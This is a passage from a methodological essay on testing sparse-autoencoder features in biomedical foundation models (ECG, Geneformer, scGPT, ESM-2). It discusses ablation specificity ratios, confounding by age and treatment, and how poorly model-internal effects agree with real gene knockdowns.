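A feature's number identifies it only within one SAE's dictionary. A claim that the ECG model relies on a particular feature therefore needs to be tested with several SAEs. These should preferably be trained on different samples of recordings as well as from different seeds, because runs on identical data can share quirks. The experimenter would match the features by direction and activation on one group of patients, ablate each version on another group, and compare the drops in the model's output patient by patient. If the readout is linear, the drops take only a short calculation.

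If the drops are similar across runs, the experimenter can make a claim about the feature and report how many runs it held in. If single features don't recur but their subspace does, the experimenter should remove the whole subspace in each run and make the claim about the subspace. If neither recurs, the result still shows the effect of subtracting one particular vector, which may be enough for someone auditing a fixed readout.

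Researchers can also build a dictionary from features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. A feature chosen for ablation from such a dictionary would be more likely to be found again in other runs, but experimenters would still need to check its effect there.

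## From effects in the model to effects in biology

An ablation can show that a model's output depends on a feature, but not that the thing the feature represents has any effect in a cell or a patient. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe a similar gap with a flagpole and its shadow. A model can calculate the pole's height exactly from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. Removing the model's feature for shadow length would ruin the prediction, but shortening the real shadow by building a wall where it falls wouldn't make the pole shorter.

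Better models and better explanations don't by themselves show that an effect in the model is also an effect in biology. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that scientists judge a model by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and judge an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model reaches its answers the way nature produces the outcomes. Posner and colleagues cite an experiment in which models predicted planets' paths accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics.

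*Position* (2026) lists assumptions behind causal claims about the model itself, for example that each SAE feature represents a single concept. Even if all of them hold, a feature could represent something that doesn't influence the outcome.

### A mortality score that tracks age or treatment

When Duan and colleagues removed one feature from the ECG model's embedding, the logit for death within a year fell by 0.27. Suppose that feature had represented pacemaker spikes. Patients with pacemakers tend to be old and to have heart disease, so a mortality readout could easily have a positive weight on that feature, and removing it would lower the predicted risk. But switching off the pacemakers would raise the actual risk of death for many of these patients. The ablation would correctly measure how the feature affects the readout, but a reader who took it as the effect of treatment would get the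 direction wrong.

A feature can also drive the score because it tracks age. Here are invented figures for 2,000 patients:

| Age | Deaths, feature active | Deaths, feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| 75 or under | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| All | 125 of 700 (17.9%) | 125 of 1,300 (9.6%) |

Within each age group, patients with and without the feature die at the same rate. In the whole sample, patients with the feature die almost twice as often because most of them are old. A logistic readout that used only this feature would have a weight of 0.71 on it, so ablating the feature would lower the logit by 0.71 in every patient who has it.

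Including patients' recorded ages in the analysis is a safer way to address this than ablating age from the embedding before training the readout, because models can entangle age with disease. In one layer of the EEG model LaBraM, edits aimed at age also destroyed the performance of the probe for abnormality.

Whether the confounding matters depends on what the model is used for. A hospital deciding which patients to monitor closely needs accurate predictions, and age is a good predictor, but a doctor trying to lower a patient's risk needs to know what causes it.

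### Removing features from Geneformer and scGPT

Researchers can compare model and biology more directly in single cells, because they can turn a gene down and measure the effect. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, removed features from two single-cell models and then compared one model's features with real gene knockdowns.

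In Geneformer and scGPT, each token is a gene. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of their relative activity, while scGPT receives a number for each gene's activity. Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models. In Geneformer, each SAE has 4,608 features and keeps 32 active at each gene. To name a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes where it was most active and checked whether they overlapped with known groups, such as genes involved in cell division.

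For the ablations, Kendiukhov chose 50 richly annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer. In 200 cells per feature, the experiment zeroed the feature, ran layers 12 to 17 and measured the change in the output logits. The target genes were those that matched the feature's annotation, and the specificity ratio was

$$R = \frac{|\text{average change at target genes}|}{|\text{average change at all other genes}|}.$$

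The median ratio was 2.36. The ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features (60%) and exceeded 10 for six. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are causally necessary for the model's computations about the biology they represent.

The highest ratio, 114.5, comes from a very small denominator. The table compares the feature with this ratio to three others from Kendiukhov's ten most specific features. The last column gives the ratio with 0.05 added to the denominator, as suggested earlier for unstable ratios.

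| Feature's annotation | Change at target genes | Change at other genes | Ratio | Ratio with 0.05 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint of cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 | 4.0 |
| Disposal of misfolded proteins | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 | 2.5 |
| Mitotic spindle, feature 4516 | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| Mitotic spindle, feature 1023 | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

Removing feature 1023 changes the model's output for that feature's target genes 13 times as much as removing the top-ranked feature does. It also damages the output for other genes more than removing the top-ranked feature damages the output for its own targets.

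Kendiukhov also reports that the average change at target genes, −0.116, was 23 times the average change elsewhere, −0.005. Feature 1023 alone accounts for nearly half of the target-gene average. Its off-target change alone would make the off-target average −0.007, so the off-target changes for the other 49 features must add up to a slightly positive number. Positive and negative changes also cancel within each feature's ratio, because the formula averages the changes before taking the absolute value.

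In scGPT, the same experiment at layer 7 gave a median ratio of 0.98, and no feature had a ratio above 2. Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' original activity values and gave every gene a placeholder value of 1.0. Features may not fire at their usual genes in these artificial cells, so the result doesn't show that scGPT's features lack specific effects.

### What the ratio owes to where a feature fires

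Only 32 of 4,608 features are active at each gene, so the average feature fires at about 14 of the 2,028 genes in a typical cell. Zeroing it changes the embedding at only those genes. Each change reaches that gene's output directly through the residual stream, even if the later layers don't use it.

Suppose a feature has 50 target genes in a cell and fires at two of them and at 12 of the other 1,978 genes. If the logit falls by 0.5 wherever the feature fires and stays the same everywhere else, the average drop is 0.020 at target genes and 0.003 at other genes. The ratio of these drops is 6.6, which equals the ratio of the firing rates (4% and 0.6%), although no gene has influenced any other.

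A feature that fires 2.36 times as often at its target genes as at other genes could therefore produce the median result even if later computation contributed nothing. Some difference in firing rates is almost guaranteed, because Kendiukhov named each feature after the genes where it was most active. The published figures don't include the two firing rates, so readers can't calculate how much of the 2.36 they explain.

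An experimenter could find out by measuring only the genes where the removed feature was inactive. Any change there must have come through attention in layers 12 to 17. If the target genes in this group still changed more than the others, the later layers would be using the feature selectively. Matched control features, which the experiment lacked, would also help.

As in the Chronos experiment, the results may also include the effect of swapping in the SAE's reconstruction, which explains only 81.6% of the variance at layer 11. The swap is unlikely to have caused a large uniform change in Geneformer's outputs, since the off-target average for three of the ten most specific features was within about 0.002 of zero. But it could still have shifted the outputs for particular groups of genes.

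### The test with real gene knockdowns

Kendiukhov then used data from CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a technique that reduces, or knocks down, the expression of a chosen gene. The cells came from K562, a line grown from a leukaemia patient. The test covered 100 genes, 48 of which code for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. For each of these 100 genes, Kendiukhov ran 20 knockdown cells through Geneformer and looked for layer-11 features whose activations differed from those in control cells.

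Turning down a single gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, and the average was 2.5 features. Kendiukhov then tested, for each of the 48 transcription factors, whether the top genes of the changed features included more of its known targets than expected. This was true for only 3 of them (6%), far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

The SAE was trained only on K562 cells, which might have limited its features. Kendiukhov therefore trained another on K562 cells mixed with cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. At layer 11, the number of matches rose to 5 of 48, but these included none of the original three. If each transcription factor was tested once at the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three matches, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

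Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the SAE or its training data. The evidence is incomplete, because both versions of the test used few knockdown cells and the same reference database, TRRUST. As Kendiukhov acknowledges, TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relationships between transcription factors and their targets. If a factor controls 200 genes and TRRUST lists 20 of them, a feature whose top genes include ten true targets would get only one match on average. TRRUST also isn't specific to K562 cells, and a factor can control different genes in different cell types.

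The test is also an indirect measure of causal knowledge. Geneformer received the gene activity measured *after* each knockdown, so it did not have to predict the consequences. The experiment tested whether Geneformer's features group genes by the factor that controls them. A model that groups genes by function instead might still predict some knockdowns correctly.

### Why both results can hold

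Suppose transcription factor C switches on genes A and B, which work in the same pathway. Expression of A and B rises and falls together in the training data, so a model can learn to predict B from A. Removing a feature for A then lowers the model's logit for B without changing its logits for unrelated genes. In a real cell, reducing A's expression would not change B's, but reducing C's would lower both. The model would do well on the ablation test but could still be wrong about what controls B.

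The ablations and the knockdowns also tested different biological relationships. Of the 19,943 annotations of layer-11 features, only 112 (0.6%) concern the targets of a transcription factor, and nearly all the others describe pathways and cell functions. The ablations therefore mostly tested whether a feature affects genes that work together, while the knockdowns tested whether features match the targets of a particular regulator.

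Attention gives similar results. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting the effects of perturbations from the attention between genes, compared with 0.81–0.88 for simple measures of individual genes. Removing attention heads that seemed to represent regulation did not make the predictions worse, although other heads could have compensated for the ones removed.

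### Tracing the links between features

In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) separates "model-internal" causes from biological ones and tests how well they agree. Kendiukhov removed one feature at a time from Geneformer or scGPT and measured the change in every SAE feature in the later layers. A link counted if the average change exceeded half a standard deviation and had the same sign in more than 70% of cells. Across four combinations of model, cells and SAE training data, 96,892 links met both criteria.

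Some links between features resemble textbook biology. For example, removing a layer-0 feature for the response to DNA damage strongly reduced a layer-5 feature for unwinding DNA before copying it. In the main Geneformer experiment, linked features shared an annotation in 52.4% of the links where both were annotated, compared with 8.5% when Kendiukhov shuffled the annotations. But Kendiukhov chose the removed features for their good annotations. With randomly chosen features, the share fell to 21.5% and 26.3% in two trials, still well above chance.

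The choice of reference data mattered too. Kendiukhov converted links between features into gene pairs, using the genes where each feature is most active. These pairs were only 1.12 times as likely as chance to appear in TRRUST, but 2.06 times as likely to appear in ENCODE, a database of where transcription factors bind to DNA. The ENCODE result is less demanding than it sounds, because 37.5% of all possible pairs count as binding in its data and a protein can bind near a gene without controlling it.

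The knockdown data provide a stricter test. If removing one feature from the model lowers another, turning down the first feature's gene in a cell should lower the expression of the second feature's gene. Raw agreement can mislead because most predictions, and slightly more than half of the measured changes, are decreases. If 85% of predictions and 55% of measurements are decreases, predictions unrelated to the measurements will still be right $0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.45 = 53.5\%$ of the time. Kendiukhov therefore calculates the agreement expected by chance for each dataset. In the table, direct pairs are those with evidence of binding in ENCODE.

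| Cells | Gene pairs | Number | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | All | 785,087 | 52.08% | 52.06% |
| K562 | Direct | 3,545 | 56.05% | 55.16% |
| RPE1, a non-cancer line | All | 816,410 | 56.40% | 56.05% |
| RPE1, a non-cancer line | Direct | 5,009 | 60.27% | 59.24% |
| T cells from donors | All | 1,557 | 50.35% | 50.68% |

Kendiukhov interprets the direct pairs as a weak but detectable sign of real regulation, noting that in K562 their excess over chance is about 30 times that of indirect pairs. The ratio is large because the indirect excess is only 0.03 percentage points. The direct excesses are 0.89 and 1.03 points, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 0.7 if every pair is independent. Many pairs share a gene, so the true uncertainty is larger, and these results don't establish a signal. The T-cell result is weak evidence either way because the removed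 features included only one of that study's 20 genes.

The links are nevertheless reproducible inside the model. For links that appeared with both 50 and 200 cells, the two estimates of strength had a correlation of 0.97, so noise in the ablations alone does not explain the poor agreement with knockdowns. The links also do not simply reflect which genes rise and fall together, because that explained less than 1% of the variation in their strength. They may instead reflect patterns among many genes, or ways of processing the data that have no counterpart in a cell.

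In the follow-up on Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed all 4,065 sufficiently active features at layer 5, one at a time, instead of choosing features by annotation. Of the 20 features with the most links, eight had no annotation, so a search restricted to annotated features would have missed them. This 40% share is about what one would expect, since 46% of all the features had no annotation, though Kendiukhov considers it strikingly high.

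The same study shows how easily a claim about the model can sound like one about biology. Kendiukhov amplified features linked to cell maturity and reports that three of them, all in the last layer, "universally push cell states toward maturity". Kendiukhov measured the similarity between Geneformer's output and the gene activity of mature cells. This similarity rose in every cell tested, by at most about 0.0025 on average. That is a change in the model's output, and testing whether real cells would mature requires an experiment on cells.

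### Mutations that silence features in a protein model

Protein models allow a closer comparison with biology because researchers can make the same change to the model's input and to a real protein. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* takes this approach with ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. The researchers trained SAEs on unmutated proteins and matched the features to known parts of proteins, such as the site where an enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy.

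The researchers then changed one amino acid at a time and counted the positions in the protein where a feature's activation fell below its normal level. The more positions where a mutation lowered the activation, the more function the protein lost in laboratory tests. The SAE was not trained on those measurements. In five tests of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, the drops in activation were concentrated in a region called subdomain IX. Biologists already knew that damage to this region severely impairs kinases.

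This is better evidence of a biological connection than a selective ablation, since the outcome comes from real proteins and the affected region makes biological sense. It still doesn't show that the features represent the reason for the loss of function. Evolution conserves some positions because almost any change there is harmful, and a mutation at such a position might silence many features while damaging the protein for an unrelated reason. Comparing mutations at equally conserved positions would test this explanation.

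Unlike an ablation, the mutation changes the whole embedding, so it can't show that ESM-2's own predictions depend on the silenced features. Testing that would require removing the features while keeping the normal sequence, then checking whether the model's prediction changes as it does after the mutation.

### Evidence that would connect a feature to biology

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of a model can suggest a biological hypothesis if other evidence makes the hypothesis worth testing. The strongest test is an intervention on the biology itself. For Geneformer, an experimenter could delete a gene from the input for an ordinary cell, record which other genes the model expects to change, and compare these predictions with the results of a real knockdown. If the predictions are more accurate than those from simple measures of individual genes, and removing a particular feature eliminates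 this advantage, the feature contributes to a correct prediction of cause and effect.

Researchers can't turn a patient's heart disorder on and off, but they can use randomised trials of treatments for a similar purpose. If a treatment corrects an ECG abnormality, the trial can show whether it also changes the feature and prolongs life. Even then, the treatment might prolong life in some other way.

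Without a trial, researchers have to adjust for confounders. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) reports a score for body-wide inflammation based on ECGs and vital signs. Among patients with a positive score, 18.9% died in hospital, compared with 5.8% of the others. The odds ratio is about 3.8 before adjusting for age and sex and 4.14 after, so age and sex can't explain the association. Sicker patients may still have both more inflammation and a higher risk of death for other reasons.

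Likewise, the analyst should test whether a feature predicts death among patients of similar age, illness and treatment. But adjusting for every available variable can be a mistake. If bundle branch block harms patients partly by making the ventricles contract out of step, adjusting for that poor coordination would hide some of the harm.

Confounders in cell data include differences between laboratories and sequencing runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer carry technical as well as biological signals. A feature that separates diseased from healthy cells might therefore reflect where each group was processed. Comparing diseased and healthy cells from the same batch would rule out that explanation.

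Outside cohorts help most when the confounding differs between them. Duan and colleagues found many of the same ECG concepts in the German PTB-XL recordings, which suggests that the features aren't specific to one hospital. But older patients die more often in every country, so a feature that only tracks age would probably predict death in a new hospital too. For the pacemaker feature, it would be more useful to compare hospitals that implant pacemakers early in the disease with hospitals that wait. If the feature predicts death mainly because it identifies very sick patients, it should predict death less strongly where patients receive pacemakers early.
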